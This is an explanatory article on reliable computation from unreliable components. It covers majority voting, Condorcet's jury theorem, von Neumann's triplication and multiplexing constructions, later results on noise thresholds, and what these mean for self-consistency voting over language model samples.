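# Reliable computation from unreliable components, and whether its theorems apply to ensembles of language model samples

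## What it means to build a reliable system from unreliable parts

Reliable computation from unreliable components is a subject within computer engineering and the mathematical theory of computation. It concerns when and how parts that sometimes give wrong outputs can be combined into a system that almost never does. John von Neumann proved in lectures in 1952 that unreliable parts can compute reliably, and engineers now use redundant parts in aircraft controls, satellites and computer memory. The same problem has come up again with language models, the programs behind AI chatbots, which can give different answers to the same question on different tries. A common remedy is to ask several times and keep the most frequent answer.

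### Three clocks and a power cut

Suppose a household has three clocks, all plugged into the same socket, and someone checks them every morning. A *component* is the unit that may fail, here one clock. A *fault* is one component giving a wrong output in one operation, such as one clock showing the wrong time on one morning. *Redundancy* means having more components than the job would need if none ever failed. The household uses *N-modular redundancy*, which means running N copies of a module and taking the majority output. With three copies, engineers call it *triple modular redundancy*. The *voter* is whatever selects the final output from the copies' outputs, here the person, who believes the two clocks that agree. An old seafaring rule advised taking one chronometer or three, but never two, because a disagreement between two clocks does not show which one is wrong.

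Faults are *independent* when one component's failure doesn't change the probability that another fails in the same operation. A worn gear in the kitchen clock doesn't make the hall clock any more likely to be wrong. But a power cut stops all three clocks at the same minute, so the person comparing them sees them agree on the wrong time. This is a *common-mode failure*, in which several components fail together from one cause. If the power goes out on one morning in a hundred, the household cannot get its error rate below one per cent by plugging more clocks into that socket. Clocks of the same make can also share a design mistake, such as the wrong date for the change to summer time.

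Engineers do not all use these words in the same way. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004), a standard source for the vocabulary, uses "fault" for the cause of a problem, "error" for the incorrect internal state that results, and "failure" for the event in which the system's service goes wrong. A wrong output from one clock, which is a fault in the sense used here, would be a component failure in that paper's terms. The paper also defines faults as independent if they have different causes and related if they share one, but notes that independent faults sometimes produce similar errors and related faults sometimes produce distinct ones. A vote depends on how often wrong outputs coincide, whatever their causes, so the probabilistic definition of independence is the one that matters for the mathematics.

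### The arithmetic of a vote

Take three components, a question with two possible answers and a voter that never errs. Each component is wrong with probability p, independently of the others. The majority is wrong when at least two components are wrong. There are three ways for exactly two to be wrong, each with probability p²(1 − p), and one way for all three to be wrong, with probability p³. The error of the vote is therefore

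3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³.

For p = 0.1 this gives 0.03 − 0.002 = 0.028, less than a third of one component's error rate. For p = 0.6 it gives 1.08 − 0.432 = 0.648, which is worse than one component. The crossover is at p = 0.5, where voting changes nothing. When p is small the squared term dominates, so components that are each wrong one time in a thousand make a trio that is wrong about three times in a million. This gain depends on the components failing independently, because only then is the probability that two given components both fail equal to p times p.

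Larger groups push the result further in whichever direction it was already going:

| Error of one component | Majority of 3 | Majority of 5 | Majority of 7 | Majority of 101 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.028 | 0.009 | 0.003 | below 10⁻²⁰ |
| 0.4 | 0.352 | 0.317 | 0.290 | about 0.02 |
| 0.6 | 0.648 | 0.683 | 0.710 | about 0.98 |

Components that are only slightly better than a coin flip do reach high reliability together, but it takes many of them. In the middle row, going from one component to seven reduces the error only from 0.40 to 0.29.

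The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published the general result in 1785, with voters in mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives the modern form. A group chooses by majority between two alternatives, one of them correct. The theorem assumes competence, meaning that every voter has the same probability of being right and that this probability exceeds one half. It also assumes independence, meaning that the events "voter 1 is right", "voter 2 is right" and so on are statistically independent. Under these assumptions, the probability of a correct majority rises as the group grows (through odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches 1.

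The probability that the majority is right approaches 1 because of the law of large numbers. In a large enough group, the share of right votes settles near each voter's probability of being right, which is above one half. A short proof shows that the majority's probability of being right rises whenever two voters join an odd group. The new voters can change the outcome only if the group was split by a single vote. If p is each voter's probability of error, one-vote majorities for the right and wrong answers occur in the ratio (1 − p) to p. Overturning a right majority takes two wrong votes, so its probability is proportional to (1 − p)p². Correcting a wrong majority takes two right votes, so its probability is proportional to p(1 − p)². Correction is more likely exactly when 1 − p is greater than p, that is, when each voter is more likely to be right than wrong.

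Independence is the easiest assumption to misread. Voters who never speak to each other can still make the same mistake, because they may all have seen the same misleading evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that theorems in which a crowd approaches certainty as it grows may count as arguments against their own premises, since no real crowd is infallible.

Even when both assumptions hold, a bare majority can be less likely to be right than the theorem's overall probability for majorities. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives the example of 14 independent advisers who are each right with probability 0.7. Before the votes are counted, the majority has a 0.938 chance of being right, with ties broken by a fair coin. After a count of 8 to 6, the chance is 0.845. When voters have equal and known competence, only the margin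 matters, so 8 to 6 is exactly as strong evidence as 2 to 0.

### Several answers from one language model

A language model produces text one *token* at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. Given the text so far, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats until it draws a token that marks the end. Before the softmax step, the software divides the scores by a number called the *temperature*. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate its effect with the phrase "So long and thanks for" and a four-word vocabulary. The most likely next word, "all", has probability 0.44 at temperature 1, 0.59 at 0.5 and 0.95 at 0.1. At 10, the four words are almost equally likely.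 As the temperature approaches zero, the procedure turns into always taking the top token. The same model with the same prompt then gives the same text every time, so a vote among its outputs gives the same result as a single sample. Users cannot always choose the temperature, though. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide* for developers who use its Claude models, Claude Opus 5 rejects any temperature other than the default.

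A *sample* is one answer drawn in this way for a given prompt, with fresh random numbers. Wang, Wei and colleagues introduced the usual method for reducing several samples to one answer in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022). They prompted a model to write out its reasoning before answering, drew many samples, extracted only the final answer from each (such as "$18" from "The answer is $18"), and returned the most common one. They hypothesized that correct lines of reasoning, even when they differ, agree on a final answer more often than mistaken ones do. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) counts the method among the most widely used techniques for improving a model's answers without retraining it.

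Condorcet's theorem does not quite fit this case, because an arithmetic problem has far more than two possible answers. The requirement changes in an interesting way. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the familiar argument that a model with a better than even chance of being right approaches 100 per cent accuracy as independent samples accumulate, and adds that a chance of 0.3 can be enough if the wrong answers are scattered. *Reasoning Planning for Language Models* (2025) makes this exact. Let the right answer have probability p₁ on each draw, and the wrong answers p₂, p₃ and so on. If p₁ is larger than each of the others, the chance that a count of N independent samples picks the wrong answer is at most the sum, over all the wrong answers, of

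exp(−N(√p₁ − √pₖ)²).

If the right answer has probability 0.3 and seven wrong answers have probability 0.1 each, the most common answer among 100 samples is right at least 96 per cent of the time, although any single sample is probably wrong. By the second half of the theorem, if some wrong answer is more likely than the right one, adding more samples reduces the chance of success towards zero at a similar exponential rate. If the right answer has probability 0.3 and a single wrong answer has probability 0.5, the most common answer is right at most 8 per cent of the time with 100 samples and less than 1 per cent with 200.

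So, given enough samples, counting finds the *modal answer*, the one the model gives most often to that question. More samples make the modal answer more certain to win, whether or not it is correct. The guide's further claim that accuracy rises steadily with the number of samples is therefore false for any question whose modal answer is wrong. A model's average exam score doesn't show whether more samples will help on a particular question, because the theorem's probabilities apply to each question separately.

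### What the theorems require

The theorems about reliable systems made of unreliable parts rest on some combination of five conditions.

Redundancy can make a system as reliable as one likes if the component fault rate is below a limit called the *threshold*, but not if it is above it. For a single vote between two answers with a perfect voter, the threshold is one half. Larger systems have their own thresholds.

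Joint faults must also be rare. Full independence guarantees a known and usually small rate of them, but a vote doesn't strictly need it. With three components and two possible answers, the vote is wrong whenever two components fail together. If the kitchen clock and the hall clock are both wrong on five mornings in a hundred, the vote is wrong at least that often, however good the third clock is. If the two clocks were independent and each wrong on one morning in ten, they would both be wrong on only one morning in a hundred. Joint faults do less harm when there are many possible answers, because two wrong answers reinforce each other only if they are the same.

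Voting also requires outputs that the voter can compare. This is trivial for logic gates, which output 0 or 1, but less so for clocks, where someone must decide whether 7:01 and 7:02 agree. It is harder still for essays and computer programs, since two correct ones may have hardly a line in common. Wang and colleagues restricted their method to problems whose final answer comes from a fixed set, but suggested that it could extend to open-ended text given a good measure of whether two answers agree or contradict each other.

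Long computations also need *restoration*, which means returning a partly corrupted signal to a clean level before the next operation uses it. Suppose a task has ten steps, each step independently goes wrong with probability 0.1, and one wrong step spoils the result. A single run succeeds with probability 0.9¹⁰, about 0.35. Running the whole task three times and taking a majority vote, which requires at least two good runs, lowers this to about 0.28, because each run is more likely to be wrong than right. Voting after every step, and starting the next step from the voted result, raises each step's success probability to 0.972 and the whole task's to 0.972¹⁰, about 0.75. Both voting schemes use thirty component operations and differ in when they vote.

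The last condition is that the voter is reliable, since that calculation assumed a perfect one. If each component is wrong one time in ten, a voter that itself fails more than about 7 per cent of the time cancels the gain from using three components. Instead of counting votes, the voter can be a *verifier*, which accepts or rejects each answer. Examples are a test suite for a program, a proof checker or another language model. With a perfect verifier, one right answer is enough, so no majority is needed. Twenty independent samples that are each wrong nine times in ten include at least one right answer with probability 0.88. If the verifier sometimes accepts wrong answers, however, each extra sample is also another chance for a wrong answer to pass.

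## Von Neumann's proof that unreliable parts can compute reliably

A computer's voter has to be built from the same kind of parts as the rest of the machine, so unlike the person comparing the three household clocks, it sometimes makes mistakes. A second voter to check the first would have the same problem. Shannon (1958), in *Von Neumann's Contributions to Automata Theory*, likened this to the old question of who will watch the watchman. Von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, gave two constructions that avoid an endless series of voters. One triplicates a network layer by layer, and the other replaces every wire with a large bundle of wires. The text comes from five lectures at the California Institute of Technology in January 1952. R. S. Pierce took notes, von Neumann revised them, and they were published in 1956.

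### A memory that fades

Von Neumann's machines are networks of small devices, which he called organs and engineers now call gates. Each has a few input lines and one output line. Every line is either on or off, and the output responds one time step after the inputs. Von Neumann assumed that every organ gives the wrong output with probability ε in each operation, independently of the state of the network and of all other faults. He only needed to consider values of ε up to one half, because an organ that is wrong more than half the time computes the opposite function correctly more than half the time.

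His first example is a memory made of one organ whose output line runs back to its own input. Once something switches it on, it should stay on forever. Let ρₛ be the probability that it is on after s cycles. It is on after the next cycle if it was on and the organ worked, or if it was off and the organ failed:

ρₛ₊₁ = (1 − ε)ρₛ + ε(1 − ρₛ).

Subtracting one half from both sides gives a simple pattern:

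ρₛ − ½ = (1 − 2ε)ˢ(ρ₀ − ½).

The probability that the loop is on approaches 1/2, and its distance from 1/2 shrinks by the same factor in every cycle. If ε is 0.01 and the loop starts on, the probability that it is still on is 0.75 after 35 cycles, 0.57 after 100 and 0.51 after 200. After 200 cycles, the state of the loop is almost no evidence about whether anyone ever switched it on. Von Neumann saw this as the main problem with faults, because they make the result of a long computation irrelevant to the question rather than just wrong.

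The final gate also limits a network's reliability. An ordinary output line comes from a single gate, which fails with probability ε however reliable the earlier gates are, so no design with such a line can have an error rate below ε.

### The majority organ

The majority organ has three inputs and outputs the value that at least two of them carry. It can compute as well as vote. Holding one input permanently off turns it into an "and" gate, and holding one permanently on turns it into an "or" gate. ("Not" comes from carrying each signal on a pair of lines, exactly one of which is on, and swapping the two.)

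Suppose that the three inputs ought to agree and that each is wrong with probability η, independently of the others. At least two of them are wrong with probability 3η² − 2η³, the same formula as for a vote of three with a perfect voter. But this voter has faults of its own. Its output is wrong if it works properly on a wrong majority, or if it misfires on a right one. Adding the two probabilities gives the error after the vote, η*:

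η* = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

Now run a computation on three copies of a machine and vote on the results. Treat the whole arrangement as one machine, build three of those, vote again, and so on. Each round applies the formula once more. What happens over many rounds depends on ε:

| Round | Error when ε = 0.08 | Error when ε = 0.20 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 0.300 | 0.050 |
| 1 | 0.261 | 0.204 |
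| 2 | 0.222 | 0.265 |
| 3 | 0.186 | 0.304 |
| 4 | 0.156 | 0.333 |
| In the long run | 0.107 | 0.500 |

The better organs reduce an error rate of 30 per cent to about 11 per cent and keep it there, while the worse ones reduce a signal's reliability from 95 per cent to 50 per cent, no better than chance.

The long-run values are fixed points of the formula, meaning error rates that a further vote leaves unchanged. One half is always a fixed point. Setting η* equal to η and dividing out that solution leaves a quadratic equation, whose smaller root is

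η₀ = ½(1 − √((1 − 6ε)/(1 − 2ε))).

The other root is 1 − η₀. The expression under the square root is positive only if ε is below 1/6. This threshold matters because one round of voting multiplies any small departure from an error of one half by 1.5(1 − 2ε), which exceeds 1 exactly when ε is below 1/6. Starting errors below one half then move towards η₀ and those above it move towards 1 − η₀, so right and wrong signals stay distinguishable however long the process runs. If ε is 1/6 or more, every starting error drifts to one half and the signal fades as it does in the memory loop.

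For small ε, η₀ is about ε + 3ε², slightly above the error rate of the last gate alone. At ε = 0.08 it is 0.107, which von Neumann gave as roughly 10 per cent. Because the majority organ is itself an unreliable component, it has to be right more than five times in six, whereas a perfect voter would improve on any components that are right more than half the time.

Keith Brueckner and Murray Gell-Mann, then young physicists, had worked on repeated voting before von Neumann. They spent a summer at the University of Illinois and contributed to his work on the problem, according to *Keith Brueckner (1924–2014). A biographical memoir* (Bialek, 2023). In a 1997 interview, Web of Stories' *Trying to make a reliable computer out of unreliable parts*, Gell-Mann recalled that they did each problem three times, took a majority vote, repeated this over and over and connected the voting units at random.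 They hoped to prove that reliability would improve exponentially as they added units. Von Neumann came for a day or so as a paid consultant and impressed Gell-Mann by solving the cubic equation for the majority voter in his head.

According to a passage from the history *Turing's Cathedral*, quoted in the blog post *reliable organization of unreliable* (2012), they showed that circuits could gradually improve a signal even with components that were wrong 49 per cent of the time. By von Neumann's formula, this is possible only if the voting units are much better than the components they vote on. If the voting units also fail 49 per cent of the time, their output is wrong at least 49 per cent of the time, even when all their inputs are right.

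Gell-Mann remembered a footnote that credited him and Brueckner with the majority voter but not with the general idea. But in the lecture text, von Neumann thanks both men for "important stimuli" from discussions in 1951 and specifically credits them with suggesting a different gate, the Sheffer stroke, which he later used for his main calculation.

### Triplicating every layer

Von Neumann called the argument so far heuristic, because it assumes that the three inputs to every majority organ should agree. That is true of organs that vote but not of organs that compute. An "and" gate often has one input that should be on and another that should be off, and then a single wrong input can make the output wrong. The only bound that always holds is that the output is wrong with probability at most ε + 3η. This is larger than η, so every computing step can raise the probability of error.

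Von Neumann therefore put a vote before each computing step. His proof goes by induction on the depth of the network, the length of its longest chain of organs from input to output. Take a network and remove the last layer of organs. The network that remains is one layer shallower, so assume that it already has a reliable version, in which each output line is wrong with probability at most η₁. Build three copies of that version. Use majority organs to vote on each triple of corresponding output lines, which ought to agree, so the formula applies and the error falls to at most ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η₁² − 2η₁³). Then put back the last layer. It can triple that error and add ε. The induction succeeds if the final result is no worse than the starting assumption:

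ε + 3[ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η₁² − 2η₁³)] ≤ η₁.

A value of η₁ below one half satisfies this only if ε is less than about 0.0073. At that limit η₁ is 0.06, so organs that fail about 0.7 per cent of the time give outputs that are wrong 6 per cent of the time. Reducing the output error to 2 per cent requires organs with ε = 0.0041.

According to *Fault Tolerance in Cellular Automata at High Fault Rates* (Pippenger and McCann, 2007), von Neumann proved that for every target error there is a gate fault rate, independent of circuit size, at which any circuit has a counterpart that does the same job and meets the target. Adding up the failure probabilities of L gates that each fail with probability ε only bounds the whole network's failure probability by Lε, which is useless once L is large.

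The cost is absurd, though. Each extra layer of depth needs three copies of everything before it, so the number of organs grows roughly as 3 to the power of the depth. For a depth of 160, which von Neumann did not consider excessive even for a conventional calculation, that is about 2 × 10⁷⁶, more than the number of electrons then thought to exist in the universe. Shannon judged the scheme to be "only of logical importance". (He described its cost as exponential in the number of components, but the count in the lectures is exponential in the depth, which in a wide and shallow network is far smaller.)

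Rearranging the network cannot remove the limit of 1/6, because it applies to a three-input majority organ even in the most favourable situation. The limit of 0.0073, however, has "no absolute significance", in von Neumann's words, since voting several times before each computing step would relax it. *Reliable Computation in the Presence of Noise* (Pippenger, 1986) gives a tidier version of the same idea, which alternates computing steps with correcting steps and uses gates that output the minority of their three inputs. When the inputs to such a gate should differ, only the two that should agree have to be correct, so Pippenger can use a tighter bound than ε + 3η. With one correcting step for each computing step, the scheme tolerates a fault rate of 1.6 per cent and roughly doubles the depth. Mathematicians later found exact thresholds for several kinds of gate.

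### Bundles instead of wires

Von Neumann's other construction, *multiplexing*, avoids the last-gate limit by changing what counts as an output. It replaces every wire in the original design with a bundle of N wires that should all carry the same value, and it never reduces a bundle to a single wire. Von Neumann reads a bundle as "yes" if at least 93 per cent of its wires are on and as "no" if at most 7 per cent are on. Anything in between is undecided and counts as a malfunction. He chose 7 per cent because his calculations showed it was the most favourable level. One failed gate, or even a few in every hundred, no longer changes the message. But whatever reads the last bundle must respond to the bulk of its wires, because using one ordinary gate to read it would bring back the limit of ε.

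Each gate of the original design becomes N gates side by side, which von Neumann called the *executive organ*. The first gate takes the first line of each input bundle, the second takes the second line, and so on. This does the required logic but degrades the signal. For example, suppose the gates are majority gates and each bundle has five lines. In one input bundle every line is on except the first, in another every line is on except the last, and in the third every line is off. The first two bundles should be fully on, so each has one wrong line, and the output should be fully on too. But the first and last gates each receive only one input that is on, so their outputs are off, and the output bundle has two wrong lines.

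After a few such operations the bundle would be in the undecided zone, so a *restoring organ* follows each executive organ and pushes the bundle back towards all on or all off. Voting after every step in the ten-step task was restoration in the same sense. A restoring organ made of majority organs splits each of the N lines into three, shuffles the resulting 3N lines and feeds them in threes to N majority organs. If a share α of the lines was on before, about 3α² − 2α³ are on afterwards, ignoring faults in the restoring gates themselves. The share of wrong lines falls most when it starts at 21.2 per cent, from which it drops to 11.6 per cent. Von Neumann compared these organs to the amplifiers in electrical circuits, which maintain the signal for the parts that perform logic.

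For the full calculation, he switched to the Sheffer stroke, now usually called a NAND gate, whose output is off only when both its inputs are on. Any logical function can be built from NAND gates alone, and two inputs are easier to analyse than three. If a share x of the lines in one input bundle and a share y in the other are on, the executive organ turns on about 1 − xy of its output lines. The restoring organ uses two layers of NAND gates. Each layer splits every line in two, shuffles the copies and feeds them to gates in pairs. The first layer turns a share α into 1 − α², which cleans the signal but inverts it, and the second inverts it back.

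Suppose gates fail one time in two hundred (ε = 0.005) and both input bundles have 95 per cent of their lines on, so the output should be off. By von Neumann's formulas, the executive organ leaves about 10.2 per cent of its output lines wrongly on, which is in the undecided zone. After the first restoring layer 98.5 per cent are on, and after the second 3.5 per cent. The output is then clearly off, with fewer wrong lines than either input had.

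### What the shuffle is for

The restoring organ works only if errors on the lines entering each majority organ are independent. When a line splits into three, the copies are all right or all wrong. If they went to the same majority organ, it would reproduce the original line. Von Neumann therefore put a fixed rewiring, which he treated as a random permutation, between the split and the majority organs, so that each one receives lines with different origins.

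The permutation doesn't make the lines fully independent. In *Evaluating the Reliability of NAND Multiplexing with PRISM*, Norman, Parker and colleagues used software that computes exact probabilities for a given circuit. While building their model, they found that an earlier analysis had wrongly treated each shuffled line as a fresh random draw from the bundle. If 18 of 20 lines are on, fresh draws would turn on all 20 with probability 0.12, but a permutation always leaves exactly 18 on. The mistake could make the system look more or less reliable than it is, though the discrepancy shrinks as bundles grow. Von Neumann's derivation starts from an exact count of the possible arrangements and approximates only for large N.

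Norman and colleagues also varied the number of restoring stages. Extra stages made the output more reliable when the gate fault rate was low, but less reliable when it was high, because the restoring gates then added more errors than they removed.

### How many lines it takes

The worst bundles that still count as "yes" have 93 per cent of their lines on. If two of them enter a NAND operation with ε = 0.005, the formulas give an output with about 5.2 per cent of its lines wrongly on, which is 1.8 percentage points below the 7 per cent limit. In a finite bundle the actual share varies by chance, with a standard deviation of roughly 0.28/√N, and a malfunction happens when chance pushes the share above the limit. Von Neumann put the margin at 0.062√N standard deviations, so malfunctions become arbitrarily rare as the bundle grows.

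The margin shrinks as the gates get worse. At ε = 0.0107, two bundles with 7 per cent of their lines wrong produce another bundle with 7 per cent wrong, so no margin is left. Above that fault rate, the risk of malfunction stays above some fixed level no matter how many lines each bundle has. This limit applies to von Neumann's arrangement of NAND gates, and later work put the threshold for NAND gates in general at about 0.089. Roy and Beiu also note in *Majority Multiplexing* that his analysis assumes very large redundancy. According to earlier comparisons they cite, tolerating fault rates near 1 per cent takes roughly a million copies.

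With ε = 0.005, the probability that one multiplexed operation malfunctions falls steeply as N grows. Michael Godfrey, who edited the lecture text in 2010, found that von Neumann's figures do not quite match his stated formula, and recalculated them:

| Lines per bundle, N | Von Neumann's value | Godfrey's recalculation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 2.7 × 10⁻² | 2.98 × 10⁻² |
| 2,000 | 2.6 × 10⁻³ | 3.08 × 10⁻³ |
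| 3,000 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.68 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 5,000 | 4.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 6.10 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10,000 | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2.90 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 20,000 | 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 9.20 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
| 25,000 | 1.2 × 10⁻²³ | 5.52 × 10⁻²³ |

To build a reliable machine, a designer first draws the network as if its gates were perfect. The designer then counts the gate operations in the whole computation, divides the acceptable error for the final result by that number, and finds the N that achieves this error per operation. Finally, the designer replaces every line with a bundle of N lines and every gate with an executive organ and its two restoring layers, which together contain 3N gates.

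Von Neumann applied this to a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes, each operating once every five microseconds, that was allowed one error in eight hours. The tubes operate 1.4 × 10¹³ times in that period, so the probability of failure per operation must be at most 7 × 10⁻¹⁴. Interpolating in his table gave N = 14,000. Each original gate requires 3N gates, so the 2,500 tubes become 105 million. He called the technique impractical for the components of his day.

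From there, reliability rises quickly with N. Increasing N by a quarter, to 17,500, makes the same computer about 1,600 times more reliable. Von Neumann also did the calculation for the human nervous system, assuming 10¹³ basic units that each act ten times a second and one serious error in 10,000 years. That needs an N of about 28,000, twice the computer's. N grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of operations, so a reliable version of a circuit with L gates needs on the order of L log L gates. Pippenger describes von Neumann's argument for this result as heuristic and credits Dobrushin and Ortyukov with the rigorous proof. They also found functions for which no method can do better.

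### Von Neumann's reservations

All of these figures assume independent faults, but von Neumann did not think real faults were independent. He chose that assumption for simplicity after describing a more realistic one, in which faults depend on the state of the network and on each other, but each organ fails with probability at most ε in any particular state. Pippenger and McCann make the dependent version precise. In their model, each gate independently becomes vulnerable with probability ε, and then an adversary who knows all the inputs and all the vulnerable gates chooses which of those gates fail. They recommend this model as insurance against small departures from equal fault rates and complete independence.

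Even in this version, the adversary can coordinate failures only among gates that were already vulnerable, so the chance that two given gates fail together is still at most ε². The model therefore excludes common-mode failures such as the power cut. The neurologist Warren McCulloch recalled in *The Stability of Biological Systems* that von Neumann used to ask about such a disturbance. Three glasses of whiskey or three cups of coffee were enough to change the thresholds at which his neurons fired, yet he could still think, speak and walk. Whiskey acts on all the neurons at once, so a proof about independent misfires doesn't explain why these abilities survive.

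Networks with feedback have a further problem, which is that a machine may remember its mistakes and perpetuate them. Von Neumann's example is a single NAND gate wired to its own input, which should be on at every other moment. One misfire shifts the rhythm, and the shifted rhythm continues until another misfire happens to shift it back. Now take a whole bundle of such gates with no shuffle between them. Each line returns to the gate it came from, so the bundle is just N separate loops, none of which can correct another. The permutation mixes the lines on every pass and lets the majority correct the rest. (Language models that read their own earlier output can also repeat its errors.)

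But a machine must be wired with one fixed permutation, and von Neumann had no proof that any fixed permutation would work. He proposed labelling the lines with binary numbers and moving the last digit of each label to the front to get the line's new position. With eight lines, line 011 would go to position 101. He offered this as a surmise with "a certain plausibility".

He also called it unrealistic to give every gate the same constant ε. A gate may fail more often with both inputs on than with one on. Its fault rate may change with its history, with time or with its surroundings, and it probably differs from one gate to the next. A better treatment, which he did not attempt, would first find the conditions under which each gate works at all, then the conditions that suit all of them together, and only then do the statistics. In his introduction, he calls the treatment of error "unsatisfactory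 and ad hoc" and says that a proper theory should resemble thermodynamics.

In *Reliable Systems Using Unreliable Units*, McCulloch writes that von Neumann was unhappy with his findings because they required neurons better than he could expect in a real brain, and far too many of them at every stage. Von Neumann asked McCulloch to take up the problem, and McCulloch spent five years on it, mostly alone.

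McCulloch came to think that von Neumann had made three unlucky choices. Von Neumann built everything from one logical function, and so gave up a kind of redundancy that logic already provides. If A is true exactly when B is true, for example, a faulty unit that reports only "A implies B" has still reported something true. He also gave each neuron only two inputs. Finally, he assumed that errors appear on the output line independently of the inputs, whereas a better design could confine many of them to combinations of inputs that don't matter. McCulloch conceded that this last assumption is right for some faults, since dying neurons often fire independently of their inputs.

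The number of inputs to each neuron made the largest difference. With neurons that err once in 200 times, McCulloch put von Neumann's requirement at 5,000 neurons in each rank for about one error in a million operations, close to the table's figure for N = 5,000. His colleague Leo Verbeek kept the same fault rate but connected every line of each bundle to every neuron. This required many more connections, but only 10 neurons per rank for the same reliability. Since all the neurons in a rank still did the same job, the useful computation per neuron shrank towards zero as reliability approached perfection. McCulloch compared this to repeating a message over a noisy telephone line, when communication engineers already knew that encoding the message works much better.

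## Later theorems on tolerable noise and their test in quantum processors

Von Neumann's limits, about 0.7 per cent for the layered design and 1/6 for repeated voting, are specific to those designs. Exact limits for the best possible design came decades later, mostly for *formulas*, which are networks where each gate sends its output to only one other gate, so the wiring forms a tree. In a general circuit, one output can go to many gates.

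### Exact limits for noisy gates

Unger (2007), in *Noise threshold for universality of 2-input gates*, summarises these results. They all assume that gates fail independently, and they count a computation as reliable if its error probability stays below some fixed level under one half, however large the computation is. Hajek and Weller proved that 1/6 is the exact threshold for formulas of three-input gates, so no other choice of three-input gates does better than von Neumann's majority organ. Evans and Schulman extended this to gates with any odd number k of inputs. The threshold is

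β = ½ − 2ᵏ⁻² / (k × C),

where C is the number of ways to choose (k − 1)/2 items from k − 1. For k = 3, C is 2, the fraction is 1/3 and the threshold is 1/6. It rises to 0.233 for five inputs and 0.271 for seven, and approaches one half as k grows.

Gates with two inputs were harder to analyse, because two inputs that disagree have no majority. Evans and Pippenger showed that NAND gates can compute any function if they all fail with the same probability and that probability is below (3 − √7)/4, or about 8.9 per cent. Unger proved that no mixture of two-input gates can tolerate more noise in a formula, and conjectured that the same is true of circuits.

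Some gates with that fault rate strengthen the signal, so a proof of this cannot rely on every gate weakening it. Suppose two wires each carry a 0 with probability 0.85 if some input bit is 0, and 0.75 if it is 1. An "or" gate that fails one time in ten widens the gap between these probabilities from 0.10 to 0.128. Unger's proof gives each signal a weight that depends on how often its wire carries a 0, and shows that the weighted signal cannot grow.

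Circuits whose wires carry more than two values can tolerate more noise. In *Reliable computation by large-alphabet formulas in the presence of noise*, Tan, Ho and Chuang (2023) showed that two-input gates with three values can do two-valued logic at fault rates up to 1/6, nearly twice Unger's limit. Their design uses the third value to signal an error.

### Why a threshold must exist

Evans and Schulman also found a general argument for why thresholds exist. Sun (2025) works through it in detail in *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities*. The argument uses *mutual information*, which measures in bits how much one signal reveals about another. If a gate flips its output with probability ε, the noisy output carries at most c = (1 − 2ε)² times as much information about an earlier signal as the correct output would. For ε = 0.1, c is 0.64. A chain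 of ten such gates, each with one input, therefore passes on at most 0.64¹⁰ of a bit, or about 1 per cent of a bit.

Gates with several inputs can make up some of this loss, because information can then reach the output by several paths. A path through m gates contributes at most cᵐ bits. If each gate has k inputs, a network of depth d has at most kᵈ paths, so the bounds for all the inputs add up to at most (ck)ᵈ bits, or one bit if ck ≤ 1. When ck ≤ 1, the output of a function that depends on a million inputs carries an average of at most a millionth of a bit about each input, so it can hardly respond to them all. Large computations are therefore impossible when k(1 − 2ε)² ≤ 1, that is, when ε ≥ ½ − 1/(2√k).

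| Inputs per gate | Exact threshold for formulas | Fault rate at which the information argument rules out any circuit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.089 | 0.146 |
| 3 | 0.167 | 0.211 |
| 5 | 0.233 | 0.276 |
| 7 | 0.271 | 0.311 |

The same argument shows that noise below the limit still requires deeper circuits. A function of 1,000 inputs needs at least 10 layers of perfect two-input gates. If the gates fail 5 per cent of the time and the output may be wrong 1 per cent of the time, the function needs at least 15 layers.

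### Why stored information needs constant repair

Dobrushin and Ortyukov proved that some functions need the logarithmic overhead of von Neumann's bundles. The reason, as Gács (1989) points out in *Self-Correcting Two-Dimensional Arrays*, is that a larger computation will contain larger groups of simultaneous faults. If a given group of m components all fail together with probability εᵐ, and the computation gives N chances for this, such a failure becomes likely once Nεᵐ is about 1. For ε = 0.01 and N = 10¹², this occurs at m = 6. The computation must therefore spread any essential piece of information over more than about log N components.

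The restoring unit in Dobrushin and Ortyukov's design has several layers of majority gates, and each gate reads three randomly chosen lines from the previous layer. If fewer than 30 per cent of the unit's input lines are wrong, fewer than 10 per cent of its output lines are wrong, even when the gates fail 1 per cent of the time. But random connections require long wires, and Gács argued that a wire's fault rate should approach one half as the wire gets longer. He therefore studied *cellular automata*, grids of identical cells that each read only a few neighbours.

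In such a grid, even storing one bit takes continual work, because faults gradually overwrite anything that nothing repairs. Gács (1986), in *Reliable Computation with Cellular Automata*, gives the example of a row of cells that should all hold 0. In each step, every cell takes the majority of itself and its two neighbours. This removes a single stray 1, but two adjacent 1s survive, because each has a neighbour that agrees with it. If cells fail with probability p, such pairs accumulate, and the row loses any resemblance to its starting state after about 1/p² steps. (Gács noted that nobody had yet proved this rigorously.)

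Andrei Toom found a rule that works in two dimensions. Each cell takes the majority value among itself and its northern and eastern neighbours. Suppose a two-by-two square of cells is wrong. The cell in its north-east corner has correct neighbours to the north and east, so it corrects itself in the first step. The cells to its west and south then do too, so they correct themselves in the second step, and the last cell corrects itself in the third. A larger patch of wrong cells also shrinks from its north-east corner.

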